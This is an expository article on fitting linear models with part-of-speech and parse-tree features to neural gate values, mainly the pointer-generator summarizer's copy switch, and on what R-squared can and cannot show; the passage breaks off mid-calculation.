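# Explaining neural gating decisions with linear models over syntactic and part-of-speech features: what explained variance can and cannot show

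## Gates, linguistic features and linear regression

A gate is a value that a neural network computes for each token of text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). It sets how much information passes through some part of the network, or which part of the network processes the token. Because a gate is often a single number with a clear function, researchers have tried to explain gates in grammatical terms. They run the network over a body of text, record the gate at every token, label the tokens with linguistic features such as part of speech, and fit a linear model that predicts the gate from those features. They measure success by R-squared, the share of the gate's variation that the model accounts for.

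In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) applied this method to a program that summarizes news articles. Researchers use much the same reasoning in work on mixture-of-experts models, a common design for today's large language models.

### Why networks have gates

A recurrent network goes through a text one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, the vector of numbers it holds at a given position. (Other kinds of network also hold a hidden state at each position, and they too compute their gates from it.) If every new token disturbs the whole state, something from the start of a sentence is easily lost by the end. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, protects its memory with gates. Its forget gate has the form

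$$f_t=\sigma(W x_t+U h_{t-1}+b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, and training sets $W$, $U$ and $b$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The network multiplies its old memory by $f_t$, so a value near 1 keeps the memory and a value near 0 erases it. An input gate of the same form controls how much new material goes in, and an output gate how much comes out.

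In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tracked these gates on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the verb has to agree with "boy" despite the plural "cars" in between. One unit stored the fact that the subject was singular. Its input gate opened at "boy" and had closed by "cars", while its forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb.

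Both terms inside the sigmoid matter for predicting the gate. A gate that depends only on the current input gives a token the same value wherever it occurs. An LSTM's gates also depend on the previous state, so the same word can get different values in different places. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) compares small models that differ only in whether the input or the state drives their gates. Input-driven gates did better on a task where the choice to store or ignore a token depends mostly on the token itself, while state-driven gates did better where the right update depends on what came before. A label on the current word can therefore explain only part of the variation in an LSTM's gate, unless the label also correlates with the history.

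The copy switch comes from a summarizer called the pointer-generator network, which See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, designed to fix a particular failure. Their baseline model wrote every word from a fixed vocabulary and got names and facts wrong. Given an article about the Nigerian politician Muhammadu Buhari, it printed placeholders for unknown words where his name belonged. The pointer-generator forms two probability distributions for the next word, one over its own vocabulary of 50,000 words and one over the words of the article, and the switch $p_{gen}$ mixes them:

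$$P(w)=p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w)+(1-p_{gen})\,P_{copy}(w)$$

The switch is a sigmoid, $p_{gen}=\sigma(w_h\cdot h^*_t+w_s\cdot s_t+w_x\cdot x_t+b)$, where $s_t$ is the hidden state of the decoder, which writes the summary, $h^*_t$ is a weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states for the article, and $x_t$ is the vector for the word just written. The closer $p_{gen}$ is to 1, the more weight the model gives to generating the next word from its vocabulary rather than copying it from the article. A word that occurs in both places can draw probability from both, so you cannot always tell from $p_{gen}$ alone where the word came from. The switch added 1,153 parameters to a model of about 21.5 million.

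Routers exist for reasons of cost. More parameters let a network absorb more from its training data, but running all of them on every token is expensive. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, filled a layer with sub-networks called experts and trained a gating network to pick a few of them for each token. Their largest layers in one series of language models held 4,096 experts, of which 4 were active at a time. In the notation of He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, a simple router gives expert $m$ a linear score $s_m=\beta_m\cdot x+\alpha_m$, where $x$ is the hidden state. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores, a set written $\mathcal{T}_K$, and weights each of them by

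$$g_m=\frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}_K}e^{s_j}}$$

All other experts get weight zero, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion per token. A router yields one number for each expert, so a researcher fitting a linear model has to choose a target, such as one expert's weight or whether the router picked that expert.

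Gu and Dao (2023) complain in *Mamba* that people now use the word "gate" loosely, for almost any multiplication inside a network. Some gates in this looser sense are useful. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that a sigmoid gate on the output of a model's attention layers consistently improved performance, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses such a gate, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). But in one version that Qiu and colleagues tested, a single layer produces 4,096 gate values for every token. Linear models over linguistic features are easier to interpret when a gate has one value per token, or a manageable number of them.

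### A sentence and its features

A part-of-speech tag is a label for a word's grammatical class. The usual tags for English are finer than those of school grammar: NNP marks a singular proper noun, NN a singular common noun and VBD a verb in the past tense, and punctuation marks have tags of their own. A parse tree records how the words group into phrases. Take the sentence "Maria sold the old car." The words "the old car" form a noun phrase (NP), and that phrase joins "sold" to form a verb phrase (VP). The verb phrase, the one-word noun phrase "Maria" and the full stop then meet at the top of the tree, its root (S). In brackets:

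[S [NP Maria] [VP sold [NP the old car]] .]

Wilber and colleagues took two numbers from trees of this kind. Root distance is a word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. Edge distance is the number of edges on the path between a word and the word before it. Edge distance is small inside a phrase and larger where one phrase ends and another begins.

| Word | Tag | Root distance | Edge distance |
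|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | NNP | 2 | (no previous word) |
| sold | VBD | 2 | 4 |
| the | DT | 3 | 3 |
| old | JJ | 3 | 2 |
| car | NN | 3 | 2 |
| . | . | 1 | 4 |

The path from "car" to the root has three edges and passes through the noun phrase and the verb phrase. The path from "Maria" to "sold" goes up two edges to the root and down two. These counts treat a word and its tag as a single node. Some parsers place the word in a separate node below its tag, which adds 1 to every root distance and 2 to every edge distance. This does not change how well a linear model fits, because the model's constant term absorbs the shift.

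The full stop stands out in every column. It has its own tag, the smallest root distance and an edge distance shared only with "sold". If a gate has high values at full stops, all three features will help to predict them, and it may be hard to tell from the data how much of the prediction to attribute to each.

Researchers don't label large test sets by hand for this purpose. Wilber and colleagues ran an automatic parser over the summaries their model generated and took both the parse trees and the part-of-speech tags from its output. The features therefore include the parser's mistakes.

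### The linear model

A linear model predicts the gate at token $t$ by adding up contributions from the features:

$$\hat g_t=b_0+b_1R_t+b_2E_t+\sum_k c_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tag}_t=k]$$

Here $R_t$ is the root distance and $E_t$ is the edge distance. Tags are categories, so each one enters the model as an indicator that equals 1 if the token has that tag and 0 otherwise. One tag has no indicator and serves as the baseline for the rest. For "car" in the example, the prediction is $b_0+3b_1+2b_2+c_{NN}$.

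The residual, $g_t-\hat g_t$, is the actual gate minus the predicted gate. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Each coefficient is the difference in predicted gate between two tokens that differ by one unit in that feature and agree in all the others. If $b_2$ were 0.02, a token across a boundary two edges larger would have a predicted gate 0.04 higher, given the same tag and depth. If $c_{NNP}$ were −0.1, the predicted gate for a proper noun would be 0.1 lower than for a token with the baseline tag in the same syntactic position. When features overlap, adding or dropping one can change the coefficients of the others and even reverse their signs.

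R-squared compares the squared residuals with the squared deviations of the gate from its own mean $\bar g$, and so gives the share of the gate's variance that the model accounts for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t(g_t-\hat g_t)^2}{\sum_t(g_t-\bar g)^2}$$

Suppose a gate takes the invented values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 over the six tokens of the example, and the model has a single feature, the indicator for the full stop. The best fit predicts 0.2 for each of the five words and 0.8 for the stop. The squared residuals add up to 0.02, and the squared deviations from the mean of 0.3 add up to 0.32, so R-squared is 1 − 0.02/0.32, or about 0.94. This is high even though the model makes the same prediction for every word, including "Maria" and "sold". Real fits need far more than six tokens, because a model with as many free coefficients as data points can usually match every point exactly, whatever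 the features mean.

### Two directions of analysis

Researchers more often connect networks with grammar in the opposite direction. They freeze a trained network, run it over annotated text, record its hidden states, and train a second, usually simple, model to predict the annotations from those states. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, call this the most common approach in the field. It has had several names but is now usually called "probing". For example, Lakretz and colleagues predicted syntactic depth from the hidden states of their LSTM and reached an R-squared of 0.85 on held-out data, after choosing the test words so that depth did not simply rise with position in the sentence. Their measure of depth counts the phrases still open at each word, so it differs from root distance. Wilber and colleagues also call their analysis probing, although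 they predict the gate from the linguistic features.

With one gate and one numeric feature, R-squared equals the squared correlation whether the regression predicts the gate from the feature or the feature from the gate. The two analyses differ because a probe can use the whole hidden state, which is hundreds or thousands of numbers, whereas a gate reduces that state to a single weighted sum. A probe tests whether information about depth or part of speech can be extracted from the hidden state, while a regression that predicts the gate tests whether the gate's value varies with depth or part of speech over a given body of text.

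A good result in one direction therefore does not guarantee a good result in the other. A probe may recover a word's depth from a hidden state even though the gate gives no weight to the numbers that encode it. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of machine translation with the same general problem. A classifier recovered tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the network's own translations had the right tense only 79% of the time.

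Regression on the gate avoids this problem, since the gate by definition does something in the network. But tags can predict a gate's decisions without causing them, as the early layers of DeepSeek-V4 illustrate. In the first several blocks, a fixed hash function rather than a learned rule picks the experts for each token from its ID number alone, so grammar plays no part in the routing. Tags would still predict some of the routing. The word "the" is nearly always a determiner and makes up a large share of all determiners, so whichever experts receive "the" will receive a large share of the determiners in any English text. A linear model would give the determiner tag a sizeable positive coefficient for those experts, and the coefficient would hold up on new text. But using "the" as a noun would change its tag without changing its routing.

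A gate's formula is, trivially, a complete explanation of the gate. The log-odds of the copy switch, $\log\frac{p_{gen}}{1-p_{gen}}$, are an exact linear function of its three input vectors, so regressing the log-odds on those vectors would give an R-squared of 1, but with 1,153 parameters that a human reader could not interpret. Linguistic features could give a shorter account in terms people understand, but with a lower R-squared and the risk that the hash router illustrates. It is still unclear whether features that predict a gate well also explain it.

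## Predicting when a summarizer copies and when it generates

The study by Wilber and colleagues applies the method in its simplest form, to a single gate with one value per token, using a few easily named features. The gate is the copy switch of the summarizer that See and colleagues published in 2017. Most language models since then have no explicit copy switch. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) traces this to the rise of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The Transformer's attention layers can already retrieve any earlier token, so researchers came to regard a separate copying mechanism as redundant. The 2017 model is also a weaker summarizer than its successors. On a standard measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) lists it at 39.5, against 44.2 for PEGASUS, a Transformer from 2020.

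### Three places where the switch is high

See and colleagues observed that $p_{gen}$ was highest "at times of uncertainty", and they named three such places: the beginning of a sentence, the join between two fragments the model has combined, and a period that cuts a copied sentence short. They did not test this observation statistically.

An article about the footballer Raheem Sterling illustrates the last case. One of its sentences begins "raheem sterling has admitted he is not ready to sign a new contract" and continues with the word "at". The summarizer reproduced the first 13 words and then wrote a full stop. Copying the next word would have produced "at", so the summarizer probably generated the full stop from its own vocabulary.

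The copy distribution that the switch mixes in comes from the decoder's attention:

$$P_{copy}(w)=\sum_{i:\,w_i=w}a_i^t$$

where $a_i^t$ is the share of attention that the decoder gives to the $i$-th token of the article as it writes word $t$. A word's copy probability is thus the attention added up over every place where the word occurs. The same attention weights also produce the context vector $h^*_t$, which feeds the switch together with the decoder's state and the vector for the previous word. No tag or parse tree appears among these inputs. If the switch varies with grammar, it does so because the three vectors vary with grammar.

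The average value of the switch depends on whether the model is being trained or tested. See and colleagues report that it rose from about 0.30 to about 0.53 during training but averaged only 0.17 on test articles. They think this is probably because the model receives the human-written summary word by word in training but must continue from its own output at test time. In testing, it copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human writers. Any regression on the switch therefore describes the model on only one kind of text, which for Wilber and colleagues was the model's own test summaries.

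### One design, two sets of news

Wilber and colleagues compared two versions of the summarizer. The first is the model that See and colleagues released, already trained on the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Articles in that dataset average 781 tokens, and their summaries average 56 tokens over three or four sentences. Much of a typical summary is already in the article, so copying works well. Wilber and colleagues trained the second version on XSum, which uses the first sentence of a news article as the summary and the rest as the source. These summaries are shorter and harder to assemble from the source text.

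Only the CNN/DailyMail model has a "coverage" mechanism, which keeps a running total of past attention so that the model does not keep returning to the same passage. The XSum model omits it because coverage slightly lowered its scores and led to worse fabrications. Without coverage, the XSum model produced some degenerate output, such as a summary that repeats "binge - watch" ten times. Differences between the two models therefore mostly, but not entirely, reflect differences between the datasets.

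Wilber and colleagues recorded the value of the switch, $p_{gen}$, and the two distributions it mixes for every token in the test summaries. Over all tokens, $p_{gen}$ averaged 0.204 for the CNN/DailyMail model and 0.828 for the XSum model. The first mostly copies and the second mostly generates, although both use the same formula for the switch.

### Entropy

To test the remark about uncertainty, Wilber and colleagues needed a measure of it, and they used entropy. The entropy of a probability distribution over words is

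$$H=-\sum_w P(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and largest when every word is equally likely. Four equally likely words give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Wilber and colleagues divided entropy by its maximum for the vocabulary, so their values run from 0 to 1. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the maximum is about 15.6 bits, so four equally likely words give only 0.13 on this scale.

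Each step in a summary has two such entropies. $H_{gen}$ measures how uncertain the model is about which word to generate, and $H_{copy}$ how uncertain it is about which word to copy. Their correlations with $p_{gen}$ are as follows:

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| $p_{gen}$ and $H_{gen}$ | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| $p_{gen}$ and $H_{copy}$ | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The switch tends to favor whichever distribution is more certain. A high $p_{gen}$ goes with uncertainty about what to copy and certainty about what to generate, which refines what See and colleagues had said.

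The way the model learns gives a reason to expect this. Training raises the probability of the correct next word $w^*$, and by the mixture equation

$$\frac{\partial P(w^*)}{\partial p_{gen}}=P_{vocab}(w^*)-P_{copy}(w^*)$$

So training raises the switch wherever the vocabulary distribution gives the correct word more probability than the copy distribution does, and lowers it wherever the copy distribution gives more. The switch will tend to move toward a distribution that puts most of its probability on one word and is usually right. The derivative contains no grammatical term, so grammar can matter only if it bears on which distribution better predicts the next word.

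Wilber and colleagues also asked which tokens produce the correlations. For each token, they converted both quantities to z-scores and multiplied them. The correlation coefficient is the average of these products, so a token with a large product contributes a lot to it. In one randomly sampled CNN/DailyMail summary, tokens with high $p_{gen}$ and low $H_{gen}$ were often punctuation, especially periods. Those with high $p_{gen}$ and high $H_{copy}$ included "has", "managed" and "sterling", which each occur several times in the article. Wilber and colleagues suggest that generation may act as a tie-breaker when the model could continue copying from more than one place.

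### The four feature sets

The regression predicts $p_{gen}$ at each token from four groups of features.

The first group of features is the summarizer's own two entropies, $H_{gen}$ and $H_{copy}$. Neither is independent of the switch, because the model computes $P_{vocab}$, the distribution behind $H_{gen}$, from the context vector and the decoder state, which are two of the three vectors that feed the switch. $H_{copy}$ comes from the attention weights that form the context vector. A good fit from these features would therefore relate one part of the decoder to another.

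The second group is the entropies of three outside language models, run over the same summaries: a model that predicts each word from the two before it, a parser that builds a syntactic tree from left to right, and a recurrent network. These entropies measure how uncertain the next word is in English text, regardless of the article. If the switch simply rose wherever the next word was hard to predict, these features would capture that.

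Wilber and colleagues included the third group, root distance and edge distance, to test See and colleagues' claim that the model generates at the joins between fragments. If the claim is right, $p_{gen}$ should be higher where the syntactic boundary before a word is larger. The fourth group is the part-of-speech tag. Wilber and colleagues had already noticed high $p_{gen}$ values at punctuation, main verbs and conjunctions in the sample summaries.

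They fitted one linear model for each group and a full model with all four. The table gives the adjusted R-squared for each fit. This measure includes a small penalty for every extra coefficient, but the test set has so many tokens that the penalty hardly matters.

| Features | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own entropies | 0.274 | 0.476 |
| Language-model entropies | 0.140 | 0.123 |
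| Edge and root distance | 0.204 | 0.049 |
| Part of speech | 0.593 | 0.230 |
| All four groups | 0.648 | 0.547 |

### Results on CNN/DailyMail

Part-of-speech tags alone explain 59% of the variance in the switch, far more than any other group of features, and adding the other three groups raises the total to 65%. The two syntactic distances explain 20% on their own. The separate figures for the four groups add up to 121%, so the groups must overlap in the variance they explain. Full stops also have a disproportionate influence on the fit. The language-model entropies explain the least, and Wilber and colleagues set them aside after this point. They suggest that the training data may be the reason, since only the simplest of the three language models was trained on the same articles as the summarizer.

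The two entropies from inside the summarizer together explain slightly more of the variance than their separate correlations would suggest. The squares of −0.47 and 0.12 add up to 0.235, but the joint fit reaches 0.274. This can happen when two features tend to rise together but affect the prediction in opposite directions, because the effect of each is clearer once the model includes the other.

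Wilber and colleagues then tested whether each group improves the prediction when the others are already there. They did this for all combinations of nested models, that is, pairs in which the larger model contains every feature of the smaller. The usual test statistic is

$$F=\frac{(R^2_{large}-R^2_{small})/q}{(1-R^2_{large})/(n-k)}$$

where $q$ is the number of added features, $n$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number of coefficients in the larger model. Every group passed, with $p<0.00001$.

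This result is weaker than it sounds because the test set is large. It has 11,490 articles, so the summaries contain several hundred thousand tokens. With 500,000 tokens, adding the three language-model entropies would reach $p<0.00001$ even if it raised R-squared by only about 0.00002, to 0.648. The test also treats tokens as independent, although neighboring words in a summary are not. Passing the test shows that a group of features adds something, but judging whether it adds enough to matter requires R-squared.

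The coefficients of the full model give the direction of each association. These are the ones that Wilber and colleagues list for both datasets:

| Feature | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| $H_{gen}$ | −0.052 | −0.099 |
| $H_{copy}$ | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| Entropy, recurrent network | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, parser | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Entropy, three-word model | 0.009 | −0.013 |
| Edge distance | 0.018 | −0.005 |
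| Root distance | −0.031 | −0.001 |
| Singular proper noun (NNP) | −0.111 | −0.089 |
| Interjection (UH) | −0.118 | −0.143 |

Wilber and colleagues do not give the scale of the entropies and distances. If the entropies were normalized to run from 0 to 1, a coefficient of −0.099 could change the prediction by at most 0.099, which is very little for a group of features that accounts for almost half the variance on XSum. The coefficients are therefore probably changes per standard deviation rather than per unit. If so, a token whose edge distance is one standard deviation above the average has a predicted $p_{gen}$ 0.018 higher, other things being equal.

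On CNN/DailyMail, $p_{gen}$ is higher across larger syntactic boundaries and lower for words deep in the syntax tree. Both effects are small compared with those of some part-of-speech tags. The coefficient is 0.636 for sentence-final punctuation, 0.269 for commas, 0.254 for colons and similar marks, and 0.156 for words such as "where" and "when". All of these can link two clauses or sentences, which fits the idea that the model generates where clauses or sentences join. The lowest coefficients are for dollar signs (−0.130), interjections, the "#" sign (−0.116) and proper nouns. The "#" stands for the pound sterling sign in this data, as in "# 100,000-a-week". The coefficient for cardinal numbers is −0.088. Sums of money and names are hard to paraphrase, and many names are missing from the model's vocabulary, so it can produce them only by copying.

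A tag's coefficient is its difference from a baseline tag, so choosing another baseline would shift all the coefficients by the same amount. The order of the tags and the gaps between them are meaningful, but the point where the sign changes is arbitrary. The order, rather than the sign, supports Wilber and colleagues' description of the most negative tags as "most likely to be copied".

### Results on XSum

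On XSum the ranking changes, and the summarizer's own entropies come first, at 0.476. Part of speech falls from 0.593 to 0.230, and the two distances fall from 0.204 to 0.049. The coefficient for edge distance is slightly negative, so larger boundaries are no longer associated with more generation. Periods, commas and colons, which had the three largest coefficients on CNN/DailyMail, do not predict $p_{gen}$ significantly.

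Wilber and colleagues' explanation is that the CNN/DailyMail model copies by default and generates words to join the copied pieces, while the XSum model generates by default and seldom has copied pieces to join. Copying also helps more on CNN/DailyMail, which is consistent with this explanation. A pointer-generator scores about 9 points higher on word overlap there than a similar model that cannot copy, compared with about 1 point higher on XSum.

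The XSum model mainly copies words that its vocabulary is likely to lack. The most negative coefficients are for plural proper nouns (−0.166), foreign words (−0.162), interjections and singular proper nouns. Verbs are associated with generation, with coefficients of 0.174 for past-tense verbs and 0.178 for past participles. The two largest coefficients are for the word "whose" (0.193) and list markers (0.179). In one sampled summary, about an accident on a rollercoaster called the Smiler, the probability of generating dropped at the ride's name and at the start of a quotation. Elsewhere in the summary, the model generated freely and wrongly said that firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article described the rescue in the past tense.

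The signs for proper nouns, interjections, $H_{gen}$ and $H_{copy}$ are the same in both models, but the syntactic associations differ. So the link between $p_{gen}$ and boundary size in the CNN/DailyMail model comes from training on data in which joining copied clauses is a good strategy, not from the design of the pointer-generator.

### What Wilber and colleagues conclude

Their main conclusion is that the CNN/DailyMail model copies names and numbers and uses generation to join or cut off copied clauses at syntactic boundaries. They conclude that the XSum model relies on generation and falls back on copying when uncertainty is high about what to generate or low about what to copy.

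For most individual results, they write that a feature is "associated with" $p_{gen}$, which a regression coefficient can establish, but they sometimes make stronger claims. They infer from the positive coefficient for edge distance that the model "has some knowledge of syntactic boundaries" and uses generation to join clauses. They also infer from the negative coefficient for root distance that the generation component produces only simple, shallow substitutions.

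Some evidence supports the inference about boundaries. The coefficient comes from the full model, which includes the tags, so it reflects more than the high $p_{gen}$ of punctuation. The shortened sentence about Sterling's contract is also grammatical, and a model with no information about where phrases end would often stop in worse places. But the regression relates the switch to a tree that a parser produced from the finished summary, and the summarizer never had that tree. The coefficient would be positive whether the summarizer tracks boundaries in some form or tracks something that usually accompanies them.

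The inference about shallow substitutions is harder to accept on this evidence, because it treats a high $p_{gen}$ as a sign that the model has substituted a word of its own, and often it hasn't. Wilber and colleagues looked at every five-token sequence in the summaries that ends in sentence-final punctuation, where $p_{gen}$ has some of its highest values. They found that 52% of these sequences also occur in the article, so the model could have copied the full stop it generated. In the human-written summaries, the figure is 12%. As Wilber and colleagues put it, high $p_{gen}$ "merely gives the model the *option* to generate novel text". Root distance may well predict how much weight the vocabulary gets without indicating how complex the model's paraphrases are. Wilber and colleagues do have other support for their view of the paraphrases, since they also forced $p_{gen}$ higher and got little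 more than synonyms and false statements.

### Summarizers without a switch

Wilber and colleagues argue that their results probably extend well beyond the pointer-generator. They base this on *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020), which studies two Transformer summarizers, PEGASUS and BART, on the same two datasets. Neither model has a switch to record, so Xu and colleagues had to define copying from the output. They count a step as copying if the last two words of the summary so far also occur side by side in the article, and as novel generation otherwise. This criterion is rough, because a pair like "of the" appears in almost any article, whether or not the model took it from there.

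They then measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each step, after discarding the least likely tokens, which together hold about 5% of the probability. On CNN/DailyMail, the median was 0.95 nats for copied pairs and 2.27 nats for novel ones, equivalent to choosing among about 2.6 and about 9.7 equally likely tokens. On XSum, the medians were closer, at 1.20 nats for copied pairs and 1.75 for novel ones.

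Entropy also varied with position in the sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, it was high for the first few words and had dropped below 2 by a fifth of the way through the sentence. On XSum, it stayed high until about four fifths of the way through. Xu and colleagues interpret the CNN/DailyMail pattern as a few hard choices about which sentence to copy, followed by many easy ones while copying it. This fits what See and colleagues had noticed about the beginnings of sentences.

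For syntax, Xu and colleagues parsed the PEGASUS summaries and counted the brackets that open or close between one word and the next. This measure is nearly the same as edge distance, which equals the number of brackets plus 2 if a word and its tag count as one node. In "Maria sold the old car.", two brackets close between "car" and the full stop, so the edge distance is 4. Xu and colleagues found that entropy tends to rise from one token to the next when many brackets lie between them, and suggest that the context restricts the model less at such boundaries. Inside short factual phrases, entropy was near zero at every word. In "16 felony counts", the entropies were 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01.

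These findings support part of what Wilber and colleagues conclude from them. Boundary size helps predict how uncertain much stronger models are, and copying is associated with certainty. But Xu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final prediction, and high entropy is not the same as a high $p_{gen}$. In the pointer-generator, the clearest cases of generation are full stops, where the vocabulary distribution has very low entropy. PEGASUS's predictions can also have low entropy at a boundary. In the phrase "driver, who has not been identified," the words of the clause had an average entropy of 2.2, and the comma that closes it had 0.1. So the link between boundaries and uncertainty in PEGASUS does not show that it has a mechanism like $p_{gen}$ that switches to generation at boundaries.

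In a follow-up, *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) used a more direct method. They removed the article and checked whether BART still predicted the same next word from the summary so far. They ran this check on both the finished summarizer and the general language model it was trained from. They classed a decision as needing no input if both predictions stayed close to the original prediction, and as dependent on the article if neither did.

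On XSum, 17.6% of decisions needed no input and 69.6% depended on the article. Most of the rest fell between these categories. A small share matched only one of the two models, which Xu and Durrett take as a sign that the model had memorized training text. Part of speech only weakly predicts which decisions need the article. Prepositions make up 13.9% of all tokens but 28.6% of those that need no input, so about 36% of prepositions need no input, twice the overall rate. By the same arithmetic, about 76% of proper nouns depend on the article, compared with 70% of all tokens.

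That is a much weaker pattern for names than the pointer-generator's coefficients show. One reason is that BART can often complete a name without the source text, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Another is probably the difference in vocabulary. The pointer-generator has to copy any name outside its 50,000-word vocabulary, while BART builds words from smaller pieces and can produce names absent from its training data. Part of the association between proper nouns and copying in the 2017 model may therefore come from its limited vocabulary rather than from proper nouns as a grammatical class.

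Explicit copy gates have recently come back into modest use. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* that current language models often fail to reproduce a long passage exactly, either switching to a plausible but wrong token partway through or continuing past the end. To address this, the paper adds a small component that chooses between copying and generating, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. This raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms. The component's inputs are the model's hidden state and the length of the longest stretch of recent output that also appears in the source. Predicting this gate from part of speech would leave out the match length, which is known to matter and is not a grammatical feature.

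Godey and Artzi built a gate into the language model itself. They added a special copy token to the vocabulary, and the probability $c_t$ that the model gives to this token determines how far it draws on a distribution over earlier positions in the text. A second quantity, $s_t$, lets the model back out when nothing there is worth copying. The next-token distribution is

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{LM}(v)+\lambda_t\,p_{CP}(v),\qquad \lambda_t=c_t(1-s_t)$$

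where $p_{LM}$ is the ordinary prediction and $p_{CP}$ the copy distribution. This is the mixture of 2017 with the direction reversed, since $\lambda_t$ near 1 means copying. Models with the gate predicted text better than otherwise identical models at every size that Godey and Artzi trained, up to 1.7 billion parameters.

In ordinary Transformers, some attention heads, known as induction heads, copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting whatever came after it. On a test with short repeated sequences, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 of these heads and the models with a copy gate had 4. Copying in an ordinary Transformer is therefore spread over many components, and there is no single number for a regression to predict, whereas a model with the gate provides one, $\lambda_t$. In a gated model with 135 million parameters, $\lambda_t$ averaged about 0.09, so the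 model still took most of its predictions from the vocabulary.

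## What R-squared measures on a bounded, lopsided gate

Wilber and colleagues found that part-of-speech tags explain 59% of the variance in the copy switch on CNN/DailyMail and 23% on XSum. Each figure is a share of the total variance, which depends on how widely the switch's values spread. The switch can only take values between 0 and 1, and on CNN/DailyMail most are low, with a cluster at the very top. With values distributed this way, a small class of tokens can account for much of the variance.

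### Explained and residual variance

When ordinary least squares fits a linear model with a constant term, the residuals have zero correlation with the predictions. The gate's variance then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_t(g_t-\bar g)^2=\frac1n\sum_t(\hat g_t-\bar g)^2+\frac1n\sum_t(g_t-\hat g_t)^2$$

The total variance equals the variance of the predictions, known as the explained variance, plus the residual variance. R-squared is the explained variance divided by the total variance.

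In the earlier six-token example, the gate averaged 0.2 over the five words and was 0.8 at the full stop. The squared deviations from the mean add to 0.32, of which 0.30 is explained and 0.02 is residual. The full stop contributes 0.25 of the explained 0.30, and the five words contribute 0.01 each.

If the only features are tags, the best prediction for a token is the mean gate value of all tokens with the same tag. The explained variance is then

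$$\sum_k w_k(\bar g_k-\bar g)^2$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tokens with tag $k$ and $\bar g_k$ is their mean gate value. Because the distance from the overall mean enters as a square, a rare tag with an extreme mean can matter as much as a very common one. A tag that covers 1% of tokens and averages 0.7 above the mean contributes 0.0049, and so does a tag that covers 49% of tokens and averages 0.1 above it.

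A single yes/no feature splits the tokens into two groups. If a share $\beta$ of the tokens has the feature, and the gate averages $m_1$ on those tokens and $m_0$ on the rest, the explained variance is $\beta(1-\beta)(m_1-m_0)^2$.

The same calculation appears under another name in research on individual neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared small language models trained from five different random starting points. A neuron has one activation per token, much as a gate has one value, although activations can go above 1. To find out what the neurons respond to, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes/no label, such as whether a token contains a digit or whether the language-processing software spaCy gives it a certain part of speech. For a neuron with activations $v$ and a label $y$, the score is the "reduction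 in variance":

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

The numerator is the average variance within the two groups, weighted by group size. This is the residual variance when each token's prediction is its group's mean, so the score equals the R-squared of a regression with the label as its only feature. In the six-token example, the variance is 0.004 among the five words and zero for the single full stop, so the weighted average is 0.0033. The total variance is 0.0533, and the score is 0.94, as before.

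With these tests, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that activate selectively for plurals, negation or particular verb forms. But the most common kind they found activates only for one word or piece of a word. A middling score for a grammatical label can be hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the neuron misses some tokens with that label or also activates on tokens without it. Suppose that plural nouns make up 10% of the text, and that a neuron's activation is 1 on half of them and 0 on all other tokens. The score is 0.47. Now suppose that plural nouns make up 5% of the text, and that the neuron's activation is 1 on all of them and on an equal number of other tokens, and 0 elsewhere. The score is again 0.47.

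The neurons that recurred across the five models also tended to have very lopsided activations, negative on most tokens and strongly positive on a few. A label that identifies those few tokens can score highly even though it applies to very little of the text.

### How much of the 59% comes from periods

On CNN/DailyMail, sentence-final punctuation (which Wilber and colleagues also call "periods" for simplicity) makes up 5% of all tokens but 92.1% of tokens with $p_{gen}$ above 0.95. Its mean $p_{gen}$ is 0.915, compared with 0.204 for all tokens.

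These figures allow a rough calculation of how much variance the period tag explains by itself. Wilber and colleagues did not make this calculation, and its results are only as exact as their rounded figures. All tokens other than periods must average

$$\frac{0.204-0.05\times0.915}{0.95}\approx0.167$$

and the variance explained by a single yes/no feature for periods is

$$0.05\times0.95\times(0.915-0.167)^2\approx0.0266$$

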